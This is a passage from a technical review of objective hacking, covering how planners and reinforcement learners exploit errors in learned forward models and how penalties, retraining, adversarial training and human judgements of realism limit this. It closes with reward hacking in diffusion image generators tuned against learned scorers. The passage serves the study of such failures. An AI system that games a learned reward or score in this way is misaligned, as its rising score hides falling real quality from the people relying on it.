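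Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how well such planners work when the goal changes. Their benchmark, *AnyGoal*, starts from four common tasks: moving between two rooms, pushing the T-shaped block, inserting a peg and moving a cube. They trained forward models on expert recordings of these tasks and tested them on eight variants with new goals.

In one variant the robot has to avoid the block instead of pushing it. Every position and movement this requires is common in the expert recordings. But the expert nearly always moves towards the block when it is far away, so movements away from a distant block are rare. Nam and colleagues used statistical checks to confirm that each variant kept the individual positions and movements within the range of the recordings and changed only how they were combined.

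*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) lists three stages at which a forward model that works from images can fail: encoding the image into a compressed state, predicting the next state, and turning that prediction back into an image. An early error carries through to the later stages. Nam and colleagues gave some of their forward models the simulator's true state so that they could examine the prediction stage alone.

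Even these models had trouble with contact. Planning success stayed the same or improved when the new goal involved only free movement, but it fell in every case where the robot had to handle an object, and there prediction error often rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Models that worked from images generally declined more, and sometimes failed on free movement too.

Nam and colleagues also replaced the recorded action with other actions and measured how much the prediction changed. The prediction changed less in states where the expert's behaviour was tightly constrained, such as on the approach to the block. This fits the idea that the forward model had partly learned to predict the expert. But a small change isn't always a mistake, because in some states the action has little effect.

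Their results suggest a less demanding form of coverage, in which recordings cover the combinations of inputs that affect each variable. Suppose a state and an action together have six variables with ten possible values each, which makes a million combinations. If each variable's next value depends on only two of the six, recordings need just 100 combinations to cover the inputs for any one variable. Free movement is close to this case, because a robot's position changes the same way wherever the block is. Once the robot touches the block, the effect of an action depends on the position, angle and speed of both, so the number of combinations grows quickly.

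*AnyGoal* measures prediction error and planning success but not the gap between predicted and real scores. All its forward models learned from expert recordings, so the benchmark shows how much narrow data hurts performance when the goal changes, but not how much broader data would help.

### Cases where broader data did not help

Kong and colleagues also tested LeWorldModel, a recent planner that searches for action sequences with a forward model on compressed states. Trained on recordings of a million actions drawn uniformly at random, it reached the goal in 10% of episodes on the large maze and in none on the giant one. They trained their own planner on four million random moves between grid points instead.

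LeWorldModel reached only 8% and 0% with expert recordings of the same mazes, however, so the low score does not favour expert data. Neither kind of recording was enough for this planner. Random data do not guarantee accurate predictions over many steps or a compressed state in which distance reflects progress towards the goal, and Kong and colleagues note that planners of this type need both.

Three reinforcement learners that train a policy to reach any given goal did clearly better with expert data than with random data. On the large maze, QRL's success rate fell from 86% with expert recordings to 33% with random ones, HIQL's from 58% to 0%, and GCIQL's from 34% to 0%. Kong and colleagues took the expert figures from another study, so the conditions may have differed in other ways, but the drops are too large to dismiss. Random recordings show what each action does. Expert recordings also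 contain long, useful routes, which a learner may need as examples if it cannot work them out itself.

Kong and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on a task with a robot arm and a cube. They kept the amount of training fixed and varied the share of expert recordings. The rest came from a deliberately disturbed expert, which followed a noisy version of its plan and took a random action one time in ten.

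| Share of expert recordings | Success, LeWorldModel | Success, Kong and colleagues' planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.633 | 0.908 |
| 25% | 0.626 | 0.933 |
| 50% | 0.623 | 0.926 |
| 75% | 0.625 | 0.905 |
| 100% | 0.710 | 0.876 |

LeWorldModel did best with expert recordings alone, and replacing a quarter of them with disturbed ones erased the whole advantage. The other planner did worst with expert recordings alone, so the same broadening of the data that hurt LeWorldModel helped it. The test did not include truly random recordings, and it measured only success, so it does not show whether LeWorldModel's plans failed because they exploited errors. PLDM reached 0.65 in a separate comparison on this task, but that comparison used only expert recordings and so did not test the effect of broader data.

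#### Knowing the rules without reaching the goal

A language model can also learn to plan from examples, without a separate forward model. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained the same language model on three kinds of plans for stacking blocks and for delivering packages. One kind came from a conventional planning program that looks for short solutions. Another came from random walks, with the final state of each walk as the goal. The third came from random walks that never revisit a state. Each training set contained the same number of plans.

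All three versions solved nearly all new problems of the sizes seen in training. To test whether they had learned the rules, Emami and colleagues stopped each plan at a random step and compared the probabilities the model assigned to every possible next action. The version trained on random walks ranked all legal actions above all illegal ones in about 81% of cases, compared with about 29% for the version trained on walks without repeated states and 9% for the one trained on plans from the planning program. Those plans show only good moves, so they don't train the model to assign a high probability to legal but pointless ones.

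The order changed on problems larger than the training problems, which had three to five blocks. With six blocks, the model trained on ordinary random walks never reached the goal, although 72% of its plans contained only legal moves. The model trained on walks without repeats succeeded in 53% of cases, and the one trained on the planning program's plans succeeded in 59%, though this last figure varied widely between training runs. With eight blocks, the success rates were 0%, 6% and 14%, respectively.

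So the training data that gave the model the best knowledge of the rules also led to the worst planning on problems of unfamiliar size. This need not be a problem for an inverse model, because the forward model only has to learn from random data what actions do, and optimisation then finds the useful ones. Emami and colleagues' language model had to learn both what actions do and which ones are useful from the same examples. Their study measures knowledge of the rules and task success. It cannot measure objective hacking, because there is no predicted score to optimise.

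### Whether broader recordings improve a learned ranking

*Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) measured how often a learned score ranks two actions in the wrong order. But its score came from a critic, a network that estimates an action's value directly, rather than from a forward model.

"Coverage" here means the chance that a robot policy succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts from the same starting position, averaged over starting positions, which differs from the term's usual meaning. If the policy succeeds with probability $q$ in one attempt from a given position, its chance of at least one success from there is $1-(1-q)^k$. A policy that always succeeds from half of the positions and never from the rest scores 0.5 for every $k$. A policy that succeeds half of the time from every position also scores 0.5 for one attempt, but practically 1 for 32 attempts.

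Sun and colleagues compared two versions of a robot policy, saved at different points in its training. Both had similar success rates on a single attempt, but the earlier version had higher coverage. Sun and colleagues collected the same number of runs with each version. From each set, they added the successful runs to the original recordings and trained a new policy by imitation. They also trained a critic on all the runs in each set together with the original recordings. Each critic then ranked the same eight candidate action sequences in new states, and they ran every candidate 16 times in the simulator to estimate how good it really was.

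| | Higher-coverage runs | Lower-coverage runs |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's ranking accuracy, threading task | 0.534 | 0.521 |
| Critic's ranking accuracy, mug task | 0.589 | 0.547 |
| Success of new policy, threading task | 0.371 | 0.321 |
| Success of new policy, mug task | 0.558 | 0.502 |

The higher-coverage runs were better on all four measures, but the improvement in ranking was small. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the critic puts in the right order, and guessing would give 0.5. On the threading task, even the better critic put nearly half of the pairs in the wrong order. Some of these may not be real mistakes, since 16 runs give only a rough estimate of an action's value.

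Broader recordings thus reduced the number of reversals but left many that an optimiser could find. The test also gives little information about the worst of them, because it measures average accuracy over eight given candidates, not how bad the action the critic would rank highest among all possible actions is.

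## Constraining the optimiser, or correcting the model where it goes

Broader recordings reduce the errors that an optimiser can exploit but seldom remove them all. Engineers can also change the objective so that the optimiser avoids regions where the forward model may be wrong. This constraint needs no new recordings but can rule out good plans along with bad ones. Alternatively, they can find out where the optimiser goes and correct the forward model there. This keeps the good plans but requires the true outcomes of actions that the recordings don't contain.

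### Penalties in the Inverter's objective

Kapitonova and Ball used constraints in both kinds of benchmark maze. For the point mass, they laid a 64-by-64 grid over the maze, marked every cell that the recordings had visited, and blurred the result so that it has a slope for gradients to follow. If $O(\hat p_t)$ is the value of this map at the predicted position, from 0 for unvisited to 1 for visited, the penalty is

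$$5\times\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-O(\hat p_t)\big).$$

It restricts where the mass goes but not how hard it pushes, so full throttle in a familiar corridor costs nothing.

The reward for being near the goal also has a weight of 5, so the penalty for a step in an unvisited place is as large as the reward for a step on the goal. This discourages such steps without forbidding them. If the forward model predicted that the mass could cross a wall in five steps and reach the goal 20 steps sooner, the shortcut would probably still improve the score. The real paths go round the wall, so the forward model presumably predicted no such shortcut. Kapitonova and Ball tried weights from 5 to 100 but report no run without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

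The simulated ant needed more help. Its objective for a 16-step plan is, in condensed notation,

$$5\,\lVert \hat p_{16}-p_g\rVert\;+\;5\,\lVert \hat q-q_{\text{up}}\rVert^2\;+\;5\,\lVert a-a^{\text{rec}}\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the predicted distance to the goal at the end of the plan. In the second, $\hat q$ is the body's predicted orientation during the plan, and $q_{\text{up}}$ is the upright posture, facing a fixed direction, that is most common in the recordings. The third term pulls each action towards the one recorded at the same moment between the same start and goal.

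Kapitonova and Ball tested the upright-body term on one of the two largest ant mazes. The ant reached the goal in 94.0% of episodes with the term and 83.0% without it, averaged over four trained networks with 100 episodes each. They did not test a version without the pull towards recorded actions, so its contribution is unknown.

The ablation does not show that hacking was the problem either. Kapitonova and Ball suspected it but did not isolate it on this benchmark, and an ant that stays upright may simply walk better. The upright-body term also depends on the forward model whose errors it is supposed to guard against. It compares the predicted posture with the upright one, so if the forward model wrongly predicts that a falling ant stays upright, the penalty is zero. The term can help only if the forward model predicts some of the tilting, or if plans that keep the predicted body upright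 also tend to stay close to the training data.

The pull towards recorded actions does not have this weakness, since the actions are known exactly. But Kapitonova and Ball call the two additions "conceptually unsatisfactory", because anchoring the actions to the data partly works against the method's aim of finding better actions than the recorded ones. It also brings back a mild form of the averaging problem, because a squared penalty pulls the network towards the mean of the recorded actions, which may be a bad action where they disagree.

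The robot that falls at torques above 1 shows how hard it is to choose the strength of such a penalty. Its careful operator recorded torques from 0 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.4, and the forward model is a straight line that predicts a payoff equal to the torque. Suppose the objective subtracts a weight times the squared distance between the torque and the mean.

| Weight of the pull | Torque chosen | Real payoff |
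|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a weight of 1, the optimiser finds an action that beats every recorded one. With a weight of 0.5 the robot falls, and with a weight of 5 it loses nearly half of the possible payoff. An engineer can't work out the right weight from the recordings, so in practice somebody has to try several on the real system or in a simulator.

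### Penalties for uncertainty

Offline reinforcement learning has a more selective constraint. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the learner trains on a reduced reward,

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ measures how uncertain the forward model is about action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A common measure is the disagreement of an ensemble, a group of forward models trained on the same recordings from different random starting weights. The members agree where the data pin down the answer and tend to differ where each has to extrapolate.

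Suppose three flexible models all fit the careful operator's recordings. Above a torque of 0.8, one predicts that the payoff keeps rising, one that it stays at 0.8 and one that it drops to zero. At a torque of 2 their predictions are 2, 0.8 and 0, with a mean of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 0.82. With $\lambda=1$, the penalised payoff is 0.11. At a torque of 0.8 all three predict 0.8, so the optimiser stays there and the robot doesn't fall. The payoff is 0.2 below the best possible.

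Unlike a pull towards recorded actions, this penalty does not apply to an action merely because it is unfamiliar. If every member of an ensemble had learned that the point mass accelerates in proportion to the force, they would agree about full throttle even with little data on it, and the penalty would preserve the gain in the maze. This is the best case for constraint, because the optimiser is allowed to go off-support wherever the extrapolation is reliable.

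A method called MOPO uses such a penalty, and the argument behind the guarantee in *MOPO* (2020) is short. Let $P(\pi)$ be the total penalty that the policy $\pi$ collects, and suppose it is at least as large as the gap between the policy's predicted and real reward. If $\hat\pi$ has the best penalised score, then for any other policy $\pi$

$$J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J_{\text{model}}(\hat\pi)-P(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J_{\text{model}}(\pi)-P(\pi)\;\ge\;J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-2P(\pi).$$

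The chosen policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where uncertainty is small. If the best policy has to cross a poorly covered region, its $P$ is large, and the guarantee only weakly limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of it.

This method works only if the penalty is large enough, and nobody can compute the true error from the recordings. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that MOPO uses ensemble heuristics in place of a true upper bound. These heuristics fail when all the models in the ensemble make the same mistake. For example, three straight-line models of the robot would all predict a payoff of 2 at a torque of 2. Because they agree, the penalty is zero and does not stop the optimiser from choosing that torque, which makes the robot fall.

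In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) describe other ways to apply the same caution. MOReL stops a predicted run when uncertainty passes a threshold, while COMBO lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar states and actions without measuring uncertainty. They regard the loss of generalisation as a drawback these methods share. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO for real robots. Its policy may move cautiously beyond the recorded behaviour but is penalised for transitions about which the forward model is uncertain.

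It is hard to say how much caution reduces performance in practice. In the figures that Kapitonova and Ball collected, COMBO scored 80.3 and 57.3 on the two small ant mazes and 0 on all four larger ones, where the Inverter scored between 87.8 and 96.5. But COMBO's figures come from an older version of the recordings, and such methods struggle in long mazes with rare rewards for other reasons too. The Inverter was also constrained, and it had a separate route finder. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that caution caused COMBO's failures, only that caution doesn't guarantee success.

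### When a perfect model also fails

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned forward model with the true dynamics and left everything else unchanged. Performance should have improved with no model errors left to exploit, but the methods failed completely on most of the tasks. This is evidence against the usual explanation for the success of uncertainty penalties elsewhere, which is that they stop learners from exploiting a faulty model.

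The cause is how these methods estimate long-term reward. They simulate only a few steps from a recorded state, to keep prediction errors from building up, and then use a second network, the value function, to estimate all later reward. Training moves the value of the state where each simulated step starts towards the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. If the simulation can reach a state only on its last step, no step ever starts there, so training never corrects that state's value even though it uses it to update other states.

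For example, take a line of numbered positions with no reward anywhere. The recordings contain positions 0 to 10, each step moves at most one place, and every simulated run has three steps. Only a run that starts at position 10 can reach position 13, and only on its last step. Suppose the untrained value function happens to assign position 13 a value of 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, training then raises the value of position 12 to 99, position 11 to about 98 and position 10 to about 97. The policy moves to the right, towards a reward that does not exist, even though every prediction about where a step leads is correct.

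Sims and colleagues call position 13 an edge-of-reach state. They also found a sign of the problem in training with learned forward models, where estimated values on a standard walking task grew exponentially. Exploited errors in the predicted rewards could explain this growth only if those rewards had reached about 100 million, but they stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards. Sims and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty penalties had been addressing the edge-of-reach problem unintentionally. The penalties vanish when the model is perfect, so the methods then fail. Their alternative, RAVL, makes the value function pessimistic and keeps working as the model improves.

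An Inverter has no value function, so this failure can't occur. But the finding weakens the case for carrying uncertainty penalties over from offline reinforcement learning, since part of their success there may come from fixing a problem that inverse models don't have.

The swap also helps test for objective hacking. Hacking requires an error in the forward model, so a failure that persists under the true dynamics must have another cause. Outside robotics, Kapitonova and Ball trained an inverse model to produce control pulses for quantum bits, using known physical equations as the forward model. For one quantum bit, its median error was 0.00047, close to the 0.00043 of the standard method, which optimises each pulse separately. For two, its average fidelity was only 0.957, compared with 0.998 for the standard method. The forward model was exact for the simulated system in both cases, so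 objective hacking cannot explain the shortfall. A poor result in a maze may likewise have nothing to do with the forward model's errors.

### Retraining on the states the planner visits

The guarantee that Ross and Bagnell proved for a fixed set of recordings depends on how well those recordings cover a policy that nobody knows in advance. They address this by letting the optimiser find a policy and then recording what that policy does.

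Each round begins with the best policy under the current forward model. Half of the new recordings come from running this policy in the real system, and half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's behaviour with some random actions added. The engineer adds them to all earlier recordings, refits the forward model and finds a new policy. If the forward model makes a region look better than it is, the policy goes there, the recordings reveal the error, and the region looks less attractive under the refitted model.

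The exploration half is needed because a policy's own runs record only what that policy does. If the model made a good route look worse than it is, the policy would avoid that route, and its runs would never produce the data to correct the mistake. With both halves, the guarantee no longer contains the coefficient for the unknown final policy. It still contains the coefficient for the comparison policy, so the exploration distribution has to cover some good behaviour.

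The robot that falls at high torque shows how this approach can succeed in few trials, though some of them end in falls. Suppose a flexible forward model places the drop halfway between the highest torque known to be safe and the lowest known to cause a fall, and the optimiser chooses a torque just below it. Starting from the careful recordings, the robot falls three times, at torques of 2, 1.4 and 1.1. The fourth attempt, at 0.95, succeeds and already beats every recorded action. The robot never tries negative torques, which make up half of the range and which uniform data would have covered in full.

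Retraining can't fix a model of the wrong type. A straight line has its maximum at one end of the range, so the optimiser would keep choosing 2 or −2 after any number of rounds. Ross and Bagnell explicitly assume that some model of the chosen type fits the accumulated recordings well. They don't require the model to match the real system exactly, although earlier guarantees did.

They describe the procedure as a formal version of what control engineers already do when a controller performs poorly, and report that it also did better than training on fixed data in simulated helicopter aerobatics. Similarly, in the DreamerV3 experiments of Chen, Shi and colleagues, making the agent's own runs a tenth of the training data was enough to restore its scores.

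### Online and adversarial retraining

Agrawal and colleagues, who had measured the gap between the model and the simulator under gradient descent, tested this remedy directly by retraining the same image-based forward model in two ways.

The first, Online World Modeling, closely follows the argument for correction:

1. Take the start and end of a recorded trajectory as a start and a goal.
2. Let gradient descent find a sequence of actions between them under the current forward model.
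3. Execute those actions in the simulator and encode the images that really result.
4. Add this corrected trajectory to the data and train the forward model on it.

The second, Adversarial World Modeling, uses no simulator. It takes a recorded step, which consists of an encoded image $z$, an action $a$ and the encoded next image $z'$. It then looks for small changes to the image code and the action that make the prediction as wrong as possible, and trains the forward model to predict $z'$ anyway:

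$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\big\lVert f_\theta(z+\delta_z,\;a+\delta_a)-z'\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

Fixed limits keep $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ small. Finding the exact worst case would take a lot of computation, so Agrawal and colleagues start from a random change and take one gradient step in the direction that raises the error. This doubles the number of backward passes in training.

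The table gives the results on 50 cases per task. The first four rows are success rates in per cent. The last two are scores from 0 to 100 for how closely a simulated rope or heap of particles matches the goal shape.

| Task | Gradient planning, original model | After online retraining | After adversarial retraining | Search, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
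| Point-mass maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Passing through a door | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Two-joint arm | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |
| Particles | 74.1 | – | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| Rope | 17.7 | – | 39.5 | 39.5 |

Online retraining made no difference on two of the three tasks tested. On the third, the point-mass maze, it raised success by 20 points but did not shrink the gap between the model and the simulator. Adversarial retraining helped on all six tasks and did reduce the gap. With it, gradient planning matched or beat search on every task but one, where it trailed by less than two points, and it took less than a tenth of the time.

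The reason probably lies in what adversarial training does to the model's sensitivity. Suppose a forward model multiplies a single action $a$ by a weight $w$ to predict an outcome $y$, and the action may change by up to $\epsilon$. The worst-case error is then

$$\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\big|w(a+\delta)-y\big|=|wa-y|+\epsilon\,|w| .$$

Training on this error therefore also penalises a large $w$, which is a steep response to the action. This makes the model smoother, and Agrawal and colleagues found that the predicted score lost many of its local minima. The method adds no facts about the dynamics, and its targets are if anything slightly false, because a changed action would really have led to a slightly different image. Online retraining, which did add facts about the dynamics but nothing else, made a negligible difference to the shape of the score.

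### Whether the right data would have been enough

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data and computing power alone will not make gradient planning viable. This challenges the idea that hacking comes from gaps in the training data's coverage. The online recordings came from plans that gradient descent had chosen, so by Ross and Bagnell's argument they should have been the most useful kind of data.

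The result is less decisive than it looks. Online retraining made a single pass, with a small learning rate, over 500 new runs in the point-mass maze and at most 6,000 on the other tasks, but the theoretical guarantee concerns many rounds of fitting and replanning. After a few rounds, the optimiser may have moved from exploiting the corrected errors to exploiting new ones. Executing a plan also corrects the forward model only along the path the system actually follows, so it does not correct the model at any codes the search passes through that correspond to no real image.

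It is also unclear how much of the adversarial method's gain on the door task came from the worst-case changes. Agrawal and colleagues varied the size of the changes from zero upwards and reported no consistent effect until the changes to the image code became very large. If a size of zero works as well as the others, some of the gain came from additional training on the old recordings.

Even so, the experiment counts against the strong claim that the right data are always enough. A forward model can be accurate on the recorded paths and still have a jagged score between them. An inverse model may be less affected by false minima than a test-time planner, because a false minimum that appears from only one starting state has little influence on the inverse model's weights. This is a reason to expect random data to work better for inverse models than for gradient planners, but Agrawal and colleagues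 trained no inverse model. Smoothing the forward model might well help inverse models too.

### Combining caution with exploration

Constraint and correction can interfere with each other. If a cautious policy also collects the new recordings, it avoids the uncertain regions, so the forward model never improves there and the policy has to stay cautious. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, address this in imitation learning by training two policies on one shared forward model. The main policy does the task and pays a penalty for uncertainty. A second policy, the explorer, earns a bonus for it:

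$$r_{\text{main}}=D-10\,U,\qquad r_{\text{explorer}}=D+10\,U\,G .$$

Here $D$ scores how closely the behaviour resembles the expert's, and $U$ is the disagreement of an ensemble. The factor $G$, between 0 and 1, measures whether the main policy could return to expert-like behaviour from the end of the explorer's predicted run. $G$ keeps the explorer from collecting strange but useless experiences, a problem that also limited the curiosity-driven recordings in Bateman and colleagues' tests.

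In a 500-step episode, the explorer takes over for 15 stretches of ten steps each, and the main policy acts the rest of the time. Both learn from every step, but only the main policy is used afterwards. Chen, Wang and colleagues report greater robustness and better imitation for the same amount of real interaction in tests of locomotion, navigation and manipulation.

The method is still risky because the forward model itself estimates recoverability, and the explorer seeks out the places where that model is least certain. An overoptimistic prediction could send a real robot somewhere it can't return from. A robot can still fall within a ten-step stretch, although keeping the stretches short limits how far the explorer can stray before the main policy takes over again.

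### Human judgements of realism

Correcting a forward model without using the real system requires some other evidence of how that system behaves. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose using human judgement, where a person compares two short predicted sequences and picks the more realistic one. Anyone can see that an object should not pass through a wall, even though few people could demonstrate the right torques for a walking robot.

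The training rule resembles the one commonly used to learn a reward model from human preferences. Let $\ell(\sigma)$ be the log-likelihood of a sequence $\sigma$, which measures how probable the forward model considers its transitions. The probability that a person prefers $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_1$ is modelled as

$$P(\sigma_0\succ\sigma_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma_0)-\ell(\sigma_1))}} .$$

Each judgement adjusts the forward model so that the preferred sequence becomes more probable relative to the other. A log-likelihood difference of 2, for instance, corresponds to a preference probability of 88%.

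People have to judge how realistic a result is, not how successful it is. If the faster of two maze runs cuts through a wall, a person asked which run is better may well choose it, and that answer would reinforce the exploit. The same person would reject that run if asked which is more realistic.

One comparison carries little information. The forward models trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match or beat models trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW, the improved version, starts from a model trained on recordings and selects starting states in proportion to how much an ensemble of models disagrees about them. The table gives the share of correct predictions in simulated mazes. Each ensemble member first learned from 500 transitions, and both repair methods then used 1,600 comparisons.

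| Maze | Before repair | Questions about random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Choosing the comparisons well also protected what the model had already learned. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 comparisons from random states raised the prediction error from 0.038 to 0.043, while the same number chosen by RENEW lowered it to 0.026. The advantage did not carry over reliably to two simple control tasks with continuous states, where comparisons from random states did better in the setting with more training updates.

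A program that knew the true transition, not a person, supplied every answer in these experiments, so the results show what perfect judges could achieve. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also did not run an optimiser against the repaired models. With four moves from each of 400 cells, an accuracy of 94.9% leaves about 80 wrong predictions, and an optimiser may need only a single gap in the right wall. Like uncertainty penalties, RENEW tends to miss false predictions that all members of the ensemble share, because it directs few questions to them.

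The method suits gross errors, as its designers intend. A person would notice a floating ant but could not tell whether a particular torque should move a leg by ten degrees or twelve, and small errors of that kind can add up over a long plan.

### Training both networks together

Kapitonova and Ball suggest another alternative to broad data. Instead of freezing the forward model, they would train it together with the inverse model, so that it might stay accurate as the inverse model's actions change. They have not tried this.

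Whether this corrects anything depends on where the forward model gets its targets. Fixed recordings contain no outcomes for the new actions that the inverse model produces. Joint training could give more weight to recordings that resemble those actions, but the forward model still could not learn that an untried torque makes the robot fall. Learning that requires executing the actions, which makes the proposal a continuous version of Ross and Bagnell's scheme.

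The two networks would also need separate objectives. The forward model would learn only from its prediction errors, so that optimising the task score can't make its predictions more optimistic. But the forward model would then keep changing while the inverse model trained against it, and nobody has shown that the two would converge.

### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What it needs besides the recordings | What it costs |
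|---|---|---|
| Pull towards recorded actions | A well-chosen weight | Better actions than the recorded ones |
| Penalty for uncertainty | An ensemble whose disagreement tracks its errors | Good plans through poorly covered regions |
| Retraining on the planner's own runs | A simulator, or permission to execute faulty plans | Real failures, and new rounds for each new objective |
| Adversarial retraining | A suitable size for the changes | Some sensitivity to real differences between actions |
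| Preferences about realism | Many human judgements and an ensemble | Subtle errors remain |
| Random data in advance | A simulator, or permission to act at random | Many recordings that no plan will use |

When only old records are available, as with medical treatment, the options are constraints, adversarial training and perhaps human judgement. Doctors could compare predicted courses of an illness, but these are much harder to judge than a predicted walk through a wall. A robot in a padded laboratory can fall sometimes without serious harm, so its model can also be retrained on new trials, with the falls concentrated in the regions the optimiser moves towards.

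With a fast simulator, both retraining and random data are available, and the better choice depends partly on how many objectives the forward model will be used for. Random data are collected once and are not tied to any objective. Data from a planner's own runs cover the region the optimiser reaches under one objective, and it may go elsewhere under a new one.

Kapitonova and Ball had such a simulator for their ant game. They could have kept the recordings of competent play and added a preference for recorded moves, an uncertainty penalty or a few rounds of the Inverter's own games, but they report none of these comparisons. Their result shows that random data can remove hacking caused by training on competent play, but not whether a less demanding remedy would have done the same.

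## Whether the finding carries over to learned reward models

The forward model that predicts pellets in Kapitonova and Ball's ant game is in effect a small learned reward model. Developers of language models and image generators use much larger ones. They collect people's judgements of some outputs, fit a network that predicts those judgements, and tune the generator to score well with that network. If they tune it too far, the score keeps rising while the true quality falls. Random recordings prevented the equivalent failure in the game, so judgements of a wider range of outputs might prevent it in these larger models.

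| | Ant game | Image generator | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 32 moves | An image | A written answer |
| Learned judge | Forward model that predicts pellets | Scorer | Reward model |
| What the optimiser gets from the judge | Gradient | Gradient or score | Usually only the score |
| Source of new labels | The simulator | People, or a program standing in for them | People, or a program standing in for them |

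### Backpropagating through an image scorer

Image generators are the closest case in mechanism. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it in each of, say, 50 steps. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, introduced a way of tuning such a model called DRaFT. A second network scores the finished image, for instance by how attractive people would find it. Backpropagation carries the derivative of the score back through the image and the denoising steps to the generator's weights $\theta$:

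$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r\big(x(\theta,c,z),\,c\big)\big].$$

Here $c$ is the text prompt, $z$ the starting noise, $x$ the finished image and $r$ the scorer, whose weights stay fixed. With a goal in place of the prompt and a sequence of actions in place of the image, this is nearly the rule for the Inverter. The image generator's one advantage is that its image is the real outcome rather than a prediction of one, so only the scorer can be wrong.

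Using the gradient made DRaFT more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement learning method at tuning for a standard aesthetic score. But the gradient tended to explode when it passed through many denoising steps, and Clark and colleagues got the most improvement per unit of computing time by backpropagating through only the last step. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes several related methods, including AlignProp, which backpropagates through all the denoising steps.

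Generators tuned with DRaFT also hack their objective. When Clark and colleagues tuned one on 45 animal names, its pictures improved at first and then collapsed into very similar images with high scores. In another test, they deliberately rewarded the generator for fooling an image classifier. When prompted for a mouse, it drew a mouse-shaped animal with a cat-like texture, which the classifier labelled a cat. To limit hacking, they tried stopping early, penalising distance from the original generator, and scaling down the change in its weights. The last of these worked best. All three methods constrain the generator without giving the scorer new information.

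Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, attribute the problem to the shape of the score. They compare hacking to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to an image greatly changes a network's output. Their remedy replaces the score of an image with the lowest score among its close neighbours:

$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\;\approx\; r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x r(x)\rVert}\right).$$

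Suppose one image scores 9 but some of its near-copies score only 5, while a second image scores 7 and its near-copies all score at least 6.5. Ordinary tuning steers the generator toward the first image rather than the second, and using the flattened score reverses this. Kim and Sim also apply small worst-case changes to the generator's weights, and combining these with the changes to the images worked better than using either alone.

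Like the adversarial retraining of Agrawal and colleagues, this method smooths the score without adding new information, but it doesn't retrain the scorer. Kim and Sim consider training a robust scorer of human preferences impractical because it would take a larger network and far more labelled data.

The evidence comes from one kind of DRaFT tuning, during which the sharpness of the score correlated at −0.80 and −0.67 with quality as judged by two other scorers, PickScore and ImageReward. This is suggestive, but sharpness and quality both change during training, so the correlations alone can't show that one causes the other. The two judges were also networks of the same general kind as the scorer under attack.

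### Scorers with the same blind spot

Using several scorers at once should help if they make different mistakes. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on an image generator trained by reinforcement learning, without the scorer's gradient. A human-preference scorer pushed the generator towards garish colours, while an object detector pushed it towards plain scenes with one clear object. Combining the two gave steadier progress, but every version still produced duplicated limbs and distorted objects.

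Hong and colleagues then collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had such artefacts and one that did not, and checked how often each scorer gave the clean image the higher score. A tie counts as half.

| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 0.51 |
| HPS (human preference) | 0.53 |
| Grounding DINO (object detection) | 0.58 |
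| ImageReward (human preference) | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward (their own) | 0.80 |

ImageReward, one of the judges that Kim and Sim relied on, preferred the flawed image in 62 pairs.

A short calculation shows why an ensemble of such scorers helps less than expected. If three scorers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. If they always err on the same images, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as one scorer. If each is right only 40% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than one scorer.

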